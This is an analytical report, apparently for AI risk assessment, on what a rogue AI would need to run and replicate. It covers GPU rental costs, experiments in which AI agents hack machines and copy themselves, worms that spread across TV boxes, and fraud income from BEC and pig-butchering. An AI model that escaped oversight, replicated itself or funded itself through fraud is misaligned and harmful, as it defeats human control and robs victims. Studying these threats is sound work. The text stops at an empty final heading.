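|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs or tokens | $39 | $132 | $526 | $13.50 | $100 |
| Failed attempts (estimate) | $10 | $33 | $132 | $3.40 | $25 |
| Storage (estimate) | $1 | $1 | $1 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Ordinary hosting (estimate) | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
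| Total per day, rounded | $51 | $170 | $660 | $18 | $126 |
| Total per year, rounded | $19,000 | $61,000 | $240,000 | $6,500 | $46,000 |

The GPU columns show the cost of a whole machine, which may run several agents. The token columns show the cost of one agent using 20 million tokens a day, and ten agents would cost nearly ten times as much. The table leaves out transaction fees and outside tools because those depend on how the AI makes money. It also leaves out the cost of setting up replacement copies, except for an allowance for failed attempts.

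### Rising rents, and older estimates

GPU rents rose during 2026, after years in which almost everyone expected them to keep falling. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing, found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, the rent for eight GPUs rose from $326 to $451 a day. The firm attributed the increase mainly to demand for AI agents and image and video generation, and also to a shortage of memory chips that made new servers expensive.

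Short-term rental prices have also risen, according to Silicon Data. Its chief executive said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand prices for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen 15 to 20% since January. Prices for the newest chips then rose faster. Silicon Data's November figures, reported in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, show B200 spot prices 28% higher than in May. Prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month ones, which suggests that customers were paying extra to get chips immediately.

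Renters also faced a shortage of machines in early 2026. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks on-demand H100s as sold out in February, March and April. The firm's combined index barely moved, going from $2.81 in December to $2.80 in March. SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so a shortage reduces availability before it raises prices. Half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had nothing left, and some of the larger neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers.

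An AI with plenty of money could have failed to find a host in those months. A longer contract might have helped, but buyers and sellers negotiate these privately, and the buyer usually has to prepay about 25%. For eight H100s rented for a year at $2.35 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $41,000 up front, whereas an AI renting by the hour could pay from the previous day's income.

The shortage may have eased since then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus late in the year. This is hard to reconcile with the rising November prices, unless the surplus is very recent or limited to certain sellers.

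Older cost estimates are too high or too low, depending on their date. SemiAnalysis' combined index for the H100 was $6.62 per GPU-hour in the second half of 2023, when the eight-GPU server would have cost about $1,270 a day. An estimate from that period is more than double the current cost. One based on the contract prices of October 2025 is too low, and one that also assumed rents would keep falling is even further off.

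Estimates based on token prices have mostly become too high as those prices fell. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that the abilities of frontier models reach consumer hardware within a year. Because smaller models keep getting better, the cost of a particular ability can fall even while the rent on a particular GPU rises. If a model that fits on a single A100, the $51-a-day machine in the table, becomes good enough to cover its costs through fraud, the relevant cost will be the rent on that machine rather than on the eight-GPU server.

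## What replication experiments show about the hardware needed

A single A100, the cheapest machine priced so far, is useful to a rogue AI only if a model that fits on it can sustain itself. In 2026 several groups of researchers put AI agents on test networks and told them to spread. Their experiments show how small a machine can be and still host a copy that makes further copies. In most of the experiments the agents took over machines instead of renting them, so the results also bear on whether an AI has to pay for computing at all.

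### One GPU is enough, against weak targets

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research ran more than 1,000 trials and published the results in May 2026. In the basic trial, an agent received a single instruction to break into a second machine and install a working AI on it. The trial succeeded if the new AI answered requests. Agents built on open-weight models copied their own weights, along with the software and instructions that made them agents. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which run on their developers' computers, had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

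| Model doing the copying | Machine each copy needs | Successes, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | One A100 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, installing Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4, installing Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | 12 of 36 (33%) |

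Counting refusals as failures makes some of these rates much lower. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and succeeded in only 7% of the total, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27%. The higher rates, which exclude refusals, are the relevant ones for a rogue AI, because it would be unlikely to refuse to carry out its own plan, and anyone can train refusals out of an open-weight model.

The samples are small. With 16 successes in 48 runs, the true rate could be from about 22% to 47%, so we can't be sure that the 27-billion-parameter model is better at this than the 122-billion one. The improvement over time is clearer. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, against 29 of 36 for Opus 4.6 nine months later. Small open-weight models have also improved since the tests, and the best of them would probably now succeed more than 33% of the time.

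Copying costs very little at these rates. If an attempt takes an hour and one in three works, a new copy takes about three hours of A100 time, or $5 at the rents given earlier. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% to 9% and then 6% at later steps, where the targets had different flaws. But a failed attempt doesn't stop the spread, because the earlier copies are still running and can try again. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model on a single GPU, whose individual break-ins often failed while the growing group of copies kept trying until one worked.

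The targets were deliberately easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as firewalls or intrusion detection, and each stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real websites rarely do. The instruction also told the agent which machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such environments to "soft jelly" when speaking to The Guardian, as quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI could break into a real company's servers.

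The replication experiments are more informative about what happens once an AI has a machine. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the target in 28 runs and produced a working copy in 16 of them (57%). Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter model, given access to the target from the start, copied itself in 70% of trials. An AI that rents a server legitimately also starts with access, so these two figures are the better guide to its chances. It would fail fairly often, but it could try again on the same machine.

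### Household devices

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

Their first experiment tested whether such hardware can run a useful model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory. No single box could hold the model, but together they ran it. Stanciuc (2026) reports a speed of less than half a token per second in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*.

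That comes to at most 43,200 tokens a day for all 15 boxes. The agent in the earlier cost estimates wrote a million tokens a day, which would take the boxes more than three weeks. Buying a day's output from the boxes would cost 14 cents, even at the price of the much larger Qwen3.5 397B.

The researchers also tested whether a model could get an AI running on unfamiliar hardware. According to Zhou and Freeman, a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. This is an advantage over ordinary malware, whose author has to prepare it in advance for each kind of device.

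Spreading from device to device was harder. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put an AI worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, on one of them. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, Nolan reports. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

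The models small enough for cheap devices couldn't yet spread by themselves, and the open-weight model that could was larger. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. This extrapolation concerns a simplified test. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the researchers had removed some security steps.

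Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment didn't support its headline. In posts that Nolan quotes, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The orders don't matter much here, because they affect what an AI would choose to do, not what hardware it would need. His other two points are fair, and they mean that nobody has yet shown full self-replication on household devices. The missing login is perhaps the less serious of the two, since many real devices have very poor security. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, grew to more than two million, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes.

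Anthropic's researchers expect a worm of this kind to spread slowly, with each copy taking a day or more and the number of infected devices doubling every few days. But if each copy occupied 15 devices, the number of copies doubled every three days, and nobody removed any, one copy would grow to Kimwolf's size after 17 doublings, in a little over seven weeks. Internet providers would have some chance to interfere in that time, because the worm would send very large files between devices that don't normally communicate. Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), advises making devices harder to infect and preparing for a world in which such replicators are "here to stay".

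### Renting machines, and the identity check

An AI that intends to pay for computing must find a company that will accept it as a customer. The RepliBench replication tests described earlier cover this step. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the frontier models of the time were not a credible threat, although they passed many of the component tests and were improving rapidly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for instance at navigating a provider's rental pages, but did worse at setting up copies on the machines and keeping access to them.

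Identity checks, which models of that period could not reliably pass, were a bigger obstacle than the pages for renting servers. Ordering a server is routine office work on a website, which AI companies train their models to do, whereas an identity check is meant to confirm that a particular person is behind the account. Better general ability helps a great deal with ordering a server, but it is less clear how much it helps with passing an identity check.

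Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so it can make a model look more reliable than it is. A model that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Whether a model would realistically get ten attempts depends on the task. It can usually retry a failed installation, but a company that has rejected a customer's identity documents may not let the customer try nine more times.

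AISI has since reported higher scores in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, with success on its self-replication tests rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The results include only models released by October 2025, more than a year ago, so today's models would probably score higher. The tests are simplified, and AISI explicitly does not claim that a model able to pass every component test could replicate from start to finish, so the result does not mean a 60% chance of escape. AISI had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate.

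### Software that pays its own rent

Some hosting companies require very little from customers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) presents a program that rents servers through a marketplace where customers pay in Bitcoin. A seedbox is a server that shares files with other users, in this case freely licensed videos. Each copy of the program has its own server and Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, it checks whether to extend its lease, pay for a new copy, or, if it is about to run out of money, send what remains to the copy with the most money it can find.

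A copy costs €98 for 30 days, or €3.27 a day. It is cheap because it contains no AI model and needs no GPU. The same €98 would pay for about five hours of the eight-GPU reference server. The price is more relevant to the text-file agents described earlier, which also need only an ordinary server.

The published results come from simulations in which Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real program on imitations of the Bitcoin network and the hosting marketplace, so no company received any money. In one simulation they gave the first copy €10,000 and no further income. It grew into 33 copies within 25 simulated days, and the last of them expired on day 153. Together the copies ran for 3,061 server-days, almost exactly what €10,000 buys at €3.27 a day. The program therefore spent nearly all its money on server time, but having more copies didn't make the money last longer.

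In a second simulation, which included income, the population mostly stayed between 40 and 80 copies for 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The researchers supplied this income themselves and set it at ten times the rent, partly because their imitation Bitcoin network lost about half of all payments. They stopped paying whenever the population reached 60, since their computer couldn't handle many more copies. The experiment shows that simple software can manage leases, wallets and reproduction if somebody supplies the money, but it doesn't show where real money would come from.

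The simulation tested the break-even condition without anyone trying to shut the copies down. This may explain why copies that kept smaller reserves reproduced about 50% faster while they had income and died no more often when it stopped. Larger reserves might have helped if a hosting company had been closing accounts. A real fleet built this way would be easy to stop, because every copy would buy its server from the same marketplace and automatically install any update in the project's code repository.

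### Stolen computing in place of money

An AI that takes over an A100 avoids about $39 a day in rent, and one that takes over an eight-H100 server avoids $526. Neither has to pass an identity check, so either could survive without committing fraud.

But the machines that are easiest to steal are the worst to run an AI on. Stanciuc reports that a network as large as Kimwolf would have about the computing power of 40 H100s. At the reference price, renting 40 H100s costs $2,630 a day, so each of the two million hijacked devices would save its AI about a tenth of a cent a day. An AI on 15 TV boxes would take more than three minutes to write a 100-token reply, which might do for email but would be far too slow for a phone call. It could survive and slowly spread on such hardware, but do very little else.

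Stolen hardware also limits how capable the AI can be. Nolan puts some frontier models at upwards of 5 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, these would take up 2,500 GB, nearly all the memory of four eight-H100 servers. One copy would realistically need five servers, or 40 H100s, which have as much computing power as the whole of Kimwolf. Watkins, an expert interviewed by Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that self-replication by something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was not currently feasible for this kind of reason. This objection mostly doesn't apply to models with around 27 billion parameters. Air and colleagues point out that such models can even run on consumer graphics cards, which would make home computers possible hosts too, although they didn't test any.

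The owner of a hijacked server wants the intruder gone, whereas a hosting company has some reason to keep a customer who pays on time. Cybersecurity experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. But Air and colleagues note that large transfers and busy GPUs are routine in organisations that work with AI, which also have the best machines to steal. Theft makes each new copy almost free, but the copy will probably be shut down sooner than one on a rented server.

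An AI could combine the two approaches by running on stolen machines and saving its fraud income to rent replacements when it loses them. It might then need far less than $526 a day, although it would depend on stolen machines as well as fraud income.

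## What victims report to the FBI

Estimates of fraud income usually start from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which now receives almost 3,000 a day. These complaints record what victims say they lost, not what fraudsters keep after expenses.

Victims file their complaints on IC3's website. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the form has separate fields for the loss, the payment method and the recipient, plus a space to describe what happened. It has no field for the type of crime. IC3 used to let victims choose one, but they mostly chose wrongly, which could send a complaint to the wrong investigators. Analysts now review the complaints and decide the crime type and the actual loss. The resulting "adjusted" losses should be closer to what victims really lost than the "exposed" losses in some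 FBI announcements about BEC, but the analysts still depend on what the victim wrote.

### The totals for 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives total losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The averages below are the losses divided by the number of complaints.

| Category | Complaints | Reported loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | $20,700 |
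| All investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.649 billion | $118,500 |
| Cryptocurrency investment fraud | 61,559 | $7.228 billion | $117,400 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | $123,000 |

The FBI attributes about $17.7 billion of the $20.877 billion to "cyber-enabled fraud". The rest includes crimes such as ransomware and data breaches.

Cryptocurrency investment fraud is the FBI category closest to pig-butchering, and the FBI's description of it closely matches FinCEN's account of pig-butchering. But the category probably also includes fake investments that involved no long friendship, and it leaves out some pig-butchering. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so an analyst may file a case under romance fraud if the scammer courted the victim. Romance complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for another $395 million in reported losses.

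The eight-GPU reference server has an estimated full cost of $660 a day, so the average BEC loss of $123,000 would keep one copy running for about six months. But the average is a poor guide to a typical fraud, as figures from Singapore show. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* counts 37,308 scam cases and S$913.1 million in losses, or about S$24,500 per case. The median loss was only S$1,644, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026), and about 5% of cases involved S$100,000 or more. A small number of very large thefts pulled the average up to 15 times the median. American losses are probably similarly skewed. About one in ten of the 181,565 complaints to IC3 that mentioned cryptocurrency reported a loss of more than $100,000.

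The averages also include few failed attempts, because a company that spots a forged invoice and deletes it has little reason to tell the FBI. The break-even condition requires the average across all BEC attempts, but $123,000 is closer to the average for those that succeeded.

Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for about 84% of investment fraud losses but less than 3% of losses from business email compromise (BEC). Most BEC money moves through banks, which check their customers' identities. An AI can set up a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's permission, but to collect most BEC payments it would need a bank account or a person willing to provide one.

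### Losses that nobody reports

Most fraud victims never contact the authorities. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report the crime to law enforcement. It also cites a study of mass-market fraud in which about 5% of victims complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. The Office of Justice Programs' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* found that about 14% of victims went to the police.

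The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses the 14% rate to estimate actual losses. It assumes that if one victim in seven reports the fraud, actual losses are about seven times reported losses, so it multiplies IC3's total by 7.1 to get $148.2 billion.

This calculation is shaky because it assumes that unreported losses are as large, on average, as reported ones. People are surely more likely to report losing their savings than losing $50. Estimates from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, show how much such assumptions matter. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the FTC put older Americans' true losses that year at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method. Even the low estimate is about four times the $2.4 billion that victims reported.

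The 14% rate is even harder to apply to BEC, because it comes from a survey of individuals and most BEC victims are businesses. A company may want to hide that it was fooled, but it also has a good reason to report quickly, since the FBI can ask banks to freeze the money. The Consumer Federation of America nevertheless applies its multiplier to BEC and gets $21.6 billion, a figure with very little support.

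Some victims don't report fraud because they don't yet know about it. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed.

Reported losses in Singapore, which has about six million residents, come to around US$115 per person. IC3's total, excluding complaints from abroad, comes to about $56 per American. At Singapore's rate, US losses would be around $39 billion, nearly twice IC3's figure but far below $148 billion. This is only weak evidence against the higher estimate, because Singapore's count also misses unreported losses and scammers may target its residents more or less heavily than Americans.

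Double counting can make the totals too high. Some fraudsters pose as lawyers or officials who can recover money from an earlier scam. Victims reported losing $1.4 billion to these recovery scams, but the FBI warns that this amount may include losses from the original scam. Adding up different agencies' totals would cause a larger error. The FTC's 2025 total, reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, overlaps with IC3's because the FBI shares many of its complaints with the FTC. GAO notes that the FBI does not share complaints filed on behalf of businesses, so the FTC figure probably leaves out much of the money lost to BEC.

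There may never be an official estimate of losses that includes unreported ones. GAO asked the FBI to work with other agencies on a single national estimate of this kind, but Bagdoyan says the FBI declined because it considers such work a poor use of law enforcement resources. The uncertainty about the market's size matters little for one copy of a rogue AI, since reported BEC losses alone are thousands of times its yearly costs.

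### The new AI category

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began labelling complaints as "AI Related" in 2025. The label is added to the crime type, so a business email compromise (BEC) complaint is still classified as BEC. The FBI applied the label to 22,364 complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related loss | Share of all losses of that type |
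|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI doesn't list cryptocurrency investment fraud separately in its AI figures, so we can't calculate AI's share of the category closest to pig-butchering. It does give losses for complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, but the total is $659 million in one table and $742 million in another.

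The FBI's full list of crime types also leaves almost 9,000 AI-related complaints and $95 million unaccounted for, as it adds up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million. The $95 million could matter for BEC, where the recorded amount is so small, but AI's recorded share would remain small even if the whole sum belonged to one crime type. The share would rise from 1.0% to 4.1% if that type were BEC, or from 7.3% to 8.4% if it were investment fraud.

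Average losses are higher in complaints that mention AI. AI-related investment complaints averaged $145,100, compared with $116,800 for other investment complaints. AI-related BEC complaints averaged $224,100, compared with $122,500 for other BEC complaints. AI may not be the cause of these differences. The average for AI-related BEC comes from only 135 complaints, so a few large thefts could account for the gap. People who lost more may also write more detailed complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

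### Whether AI made the difference

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". This is the usual reading, and there is a good case for it. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Each victim sees only their own messages, which look much the same whether a person or a model wrote them. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved.

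Police often can't tell whether AI was used either. In *Reports and Enforcement Actions Involving AI-Generated Deepfake Content Impersonating Public Figures*, from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, the minister explains that the police don't count these cases. Identifying AI-generated content usually takes a detailed forensic examination, which an investigation may not need and which may not give a clear answer.

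Counts can therefore differ widely. In June 2024 a Hong Kong legislator asked the government about a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams there within a year, according to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*. The security secretary answered that the city had seen three deepfake video scams since the start of 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* (2024). The study and police figures presumably cover different things.

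But the $893 million could also be too high. IC3 labels a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI, and nobody has to establish that the criminals used any. Suppose a victim sends $50,000 to a fake investment site that claims to have an "AI trading robot". The complaint would meet the definition even if there was no robot and a person wrote every message the victim received. So would a complaint from a victim who only suspected that a chatbot had written the messages. Nobody has published data on how common such cases are, but one would expect to find them in investment fraud, which accounts for most of the AI-related losses. The figure is a floor for losses involving AI only if these cases are rare or if the AI-related losses it misses outweigh them.

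Even when criminals did use AI, they might have stolen the money without it. The trend in BEC gives some reason to think so. Reported BEC losses were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. They rose by only 3% over two years in which AI became far better at writing emails and imitating voices. This counts against the idea that AI has already transformed this kind of fraud, but it doesn't prove that AI made no difference, because companies' defences may have improved at the same time and losses might otherwise have fallen.

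Reported losses from investment fraud, however, rose 89% over the same two years. AI may have contributed, but so may the growth of scam compounds that use forced labour. In Singapore, total scam losses fell by 17.9% in 2025, although scammers who targeted its residents had access to much the same AI tools.

IC3 labels a case AI-related whether a person used a chatbot to polish one email or software handled the whole conversation. In both cases, people may have chosen the victim, supplied the bank account and moved the money. Even a perfect count of AI-related losses would therefore mostly measure what criminals steal with AI's help. A rogue AI would have to do the criminals' work itself or find a way to pay them for it.

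### Where the money went

A complaint can identify the account that received a payment, but not necessarily the person who ended up with the money. The FBI describes a case from March 2025 in which a Missouri home buyer received forged instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to an account whose owner turned out to be the victim of a different scam. Fraudsters had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon reported a loss of more than $6 million to the same account, though its bank recalled the transfer.

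The totals also don't show how many groups shared the money. The $7.2 billion lost to cryptocurrency investment fraud could have gone to fifty large organisations or to thousands of small ones. Investigators can sometimes link complaints to a single group, as they did with more than $48.7 million in losses to a call-centre network in Noida, India, where police arrested six people in December 2025. About 60 networks of that size would account for a full year of reported losses to tech support scams and government impersonation, the two kinds of fraud that the FBI associates with call centres. The real number of networks is probably much higher, because police tend to go after large ones and the $48.7 million may have built up over several years.

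Complaints also leave out what the scammers spent. Victims don't know how many other people the scammers approached without success, what they paid their workers, or how much a launderer kept. The $123,000 lost in an average BEC case could have taken one person a week to steal, or twenty people a year.

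## What blockchain tracing shows about scam income

When a victim pays in cryptocurrency, investigators can follow the money beyond the address that first received it, because a blockchain publicly records the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of every payment. It doesn't record who owns the addresses. Chainalysis, which sells tracing software and data to police, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, works out which addresses probably belong to criminals and adds up what they received. Its totals are therefore gross receipts, before scammers pay anyone, including workers and launderers.

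### How tracing firms arrive at a total

Tracing often starts with an address a victim has reported. Jacqueline Burns Koven, Chainalysis' head of cyber threat intelligence, told a Senate committee that one payment can lead investigators to hundreds of payments from other victims (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). In one case, the company traced a ransom from a captive worker at KK Park, a scam compound in Myanmar, to a wallet that also held hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds.

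Investigators also need to know which addresses have the same owner. An exchange, where customers swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, gives each customer their own deposit addresses. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, the finance researchers Griffin and Mei reason that if two wallets pay into the same deposit address, one person or group probably controls both.

Chainalysis can count only the addresses it has linked to scams so far, so its totals usually rise later. It first put scam receipts for 2024 at $9.9 billion, and a year later at $12 billion, according to its chapter on scams, which Asia Times republished. Totals can also rise because the company widens what it counts. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), its annual review, explains that Chainalysis had begun to include suspected addresses, with confidence ranging from "likely" to "almost certain".

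Chainalysis has identified at least $14 billion in scam receipts for 2025. Its estimate for a given year has grown by an average of 24% by the next annual report. That much growth would bring the 2025 total to $17.4 billion, so the company expects the final figure to exceed $17 billion. The same method worked well for 2024, when Chainalysis projected $12.4 billion. But only the $14 billion consists of payments traced to particular addresses. AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale* shows that Chainalysis was still giving both figures in June 2026. The $14 billion is about twice what victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI, though it covers every kind of cryptocurrency scam worldwide.

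### Pig-butchering's share

Pig-butchering brought in 33.2% of the 2024 total, or about $3.3 billion of the original $9.9 billion. High-yield investment schemes, which promise improbable returns, brought in 50.2%. Chainalysis reports that these two types were still the largest in 2025 but doesn't give their shares. If pig-butchering kept its share, it would account for about $4.6 billion of the $14 billion total for 2025.

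The number and size of payments have been less stable than the ranking. In 2024 the number of deposits to pig-butchering scams roughly tripled while the average deposit fell by 55%. Chainalysis suggests that scammers were spending less time on each victim and approaching more of them. In 2025 the average payment across all scams rose from $782 to $2,764, but total receipts rose by only about 17%. If the average and the total cover the same payments, the number of payments must have fallen by about two thirds. It isn't clear that the market is moving toward fraud that depends on many small payments, which would suit an AI that can hold many conversations at once.

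Griffin and Mei's estimate for pig-butchering is much larger, averaging $27.8 billion a year from 2021 to 2023. They began with 9,899 addresses that victims and researchers had linked to these scams, and concentrated on the 4,512 that were on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Those addresses had received $8.3 billion. Griffin and Mei followed the money through up to five transfers, stopping earlier if it reached a known service or an address too busy to belong to an ordinary user.

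Much of the money ended up at exchanges. Scammers have little reason to send victims more than small payments to build trust, so Griffin and Mei assumed that deposit addresses that received more than $100,000 belonged to the scammers. The addresses they found by tracing had received $31.3 billion. Adding other deposit addresses that seemed to belong to the same customers raised the 2020–2024 total to $94.6 billion. About two thirds of the estimate therefore depends on the rule for matching addresses to owners. Changing the cut-offs for deposit size, number of transfers and busy addresses gives estimates of $16.9 billion to $33.8 billion a year.

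These amounts are flows through exchange accounts, which can differ from what victims paid. If a scammer moves $1 million from one exchange to another, Griffin and Mei may count it twice. The same networks also handle ransoms and other criminal money. But the researchers miss scams nobody reported, most activity on other blockchains, and anything that passes through very busy addresses. They think their total is more likely too low than too high.

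The lower figure of $5.6 billion a year is better evidence of what victims paid. It covers transfers of less than $500,000 into the scam networks from five exchanges that Western customers use, such as Coinbase. Scammers rarely keep large sums at those exchanges, so this money probably came from victims. The figure leaves out victims who used other exchanges, so it is a reasonable minimum.

In February 2024, an earlier version of Griffin and Mei's paper reported that $75.3 billion had moved into suspicious accounts over about four years. *Time* confused these flows with thefts and wrote that scammers had probably stolen more than that amount. A blog post, *More On Pig Butchering* (2024), objects that the paper made no such claim. The post subtracts everything that came from an exchange to reach a conservative figure of $35.1 billion. This removes too much, including victims' payments, because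 victims usually buy their cryptocurrency at an exchange. The same subtraction from the newer total leaves $32.1 billion over five years, or $6.4 billion a year.

Molly White, a writer who follows the cryptocurrency industry, also doubted the $75 billion, since other estimates were in the low billions. Paolo Ardoino, who runs Tether, called the paper false and misleading. Most of the traced money moved in Tether's cryptocurrency, so Ardoino had an obvious interest in disputing the paper. The researchers and Chainalysis have interests too. Griffin and Mei disclose that Griffin owns a firm that does tracing and recovery work and supplied tools for the study. They also point out that Chainalysis sells monitoring services to exchanges and to Tether, which might explain why Chainalysis's reports seldom name the exchanges where criminal money ends up.

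The two sets of estimates have moved closer together. Chainalysis originally estimated that all scams took in $4.6 billion in 2023, a sixth of Griffin and Mei's annual average of $27.8 billion for pig-butchering alone. Burns Koven now estimates more than $12 billion for every year since 2021. This supports Griffin and Mei's view that the original figure was far too low, but not necessarily their own estimate.

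### What counts as an AI-linked scam

Market totals can't tell us what one scam earns or whether AI helps. Chainalysis has tried to measure both by comparing scams whose wallets have paid a known Chinese seller of AI tools with scams whose wallets have not. The sellers, many of them on the messaging app Telegram, offer face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Burns Koven gave the results to the Senate in January 2026:

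| | AI-linked scams | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* describes the AI-linked scams as 4.5 times "more profitable", but the figures are for revenue, and scams that received more may also have spent more.

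Burns Koven doesn't define an "operation". It is probably a group of wallets that Chainalysis attributes to one scam, which isn't the same as one gang. Chainalysis once connected a fake job site to a pig-butchering scam because both sent money to the same wallets, and researchers at the security firm Proofpoint concluded that the same people ran both. The two scams could still count as separate operations. An operation could also be as small as a couple of people with a website or as large as a compound with hundreds of workers.

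People ran these scams, and AI was one of the things they bought. One seller advertised a face-changing service for $200 on Huione Guarantee, a marketplace that catered to scammers. A single payment to a seller like this could make a scam count as AI-linked, even if people wrote every message to its victims. According to Burns Koven, pig-butchering income drops noticeably during the week of the Chinese New Year holiday, which suggests that people do most of the work.

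Many victims pay in instalments, so the number of transfers is a poor guide to the number of victims. Griffin and Mei found about 454,000 payments a year from Western exchanges into the scam networks, and about 25,000 accounts at those exchanges that received what looked like trust-building payments. If each of those accounts belonged to one victim, the average victim paid about 18 times. Burns Koven takes the higher rate of transfers to AI-linked scams as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, but some of the extra transfers could come from the same people paying more often.

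### Whether the tools made the difference

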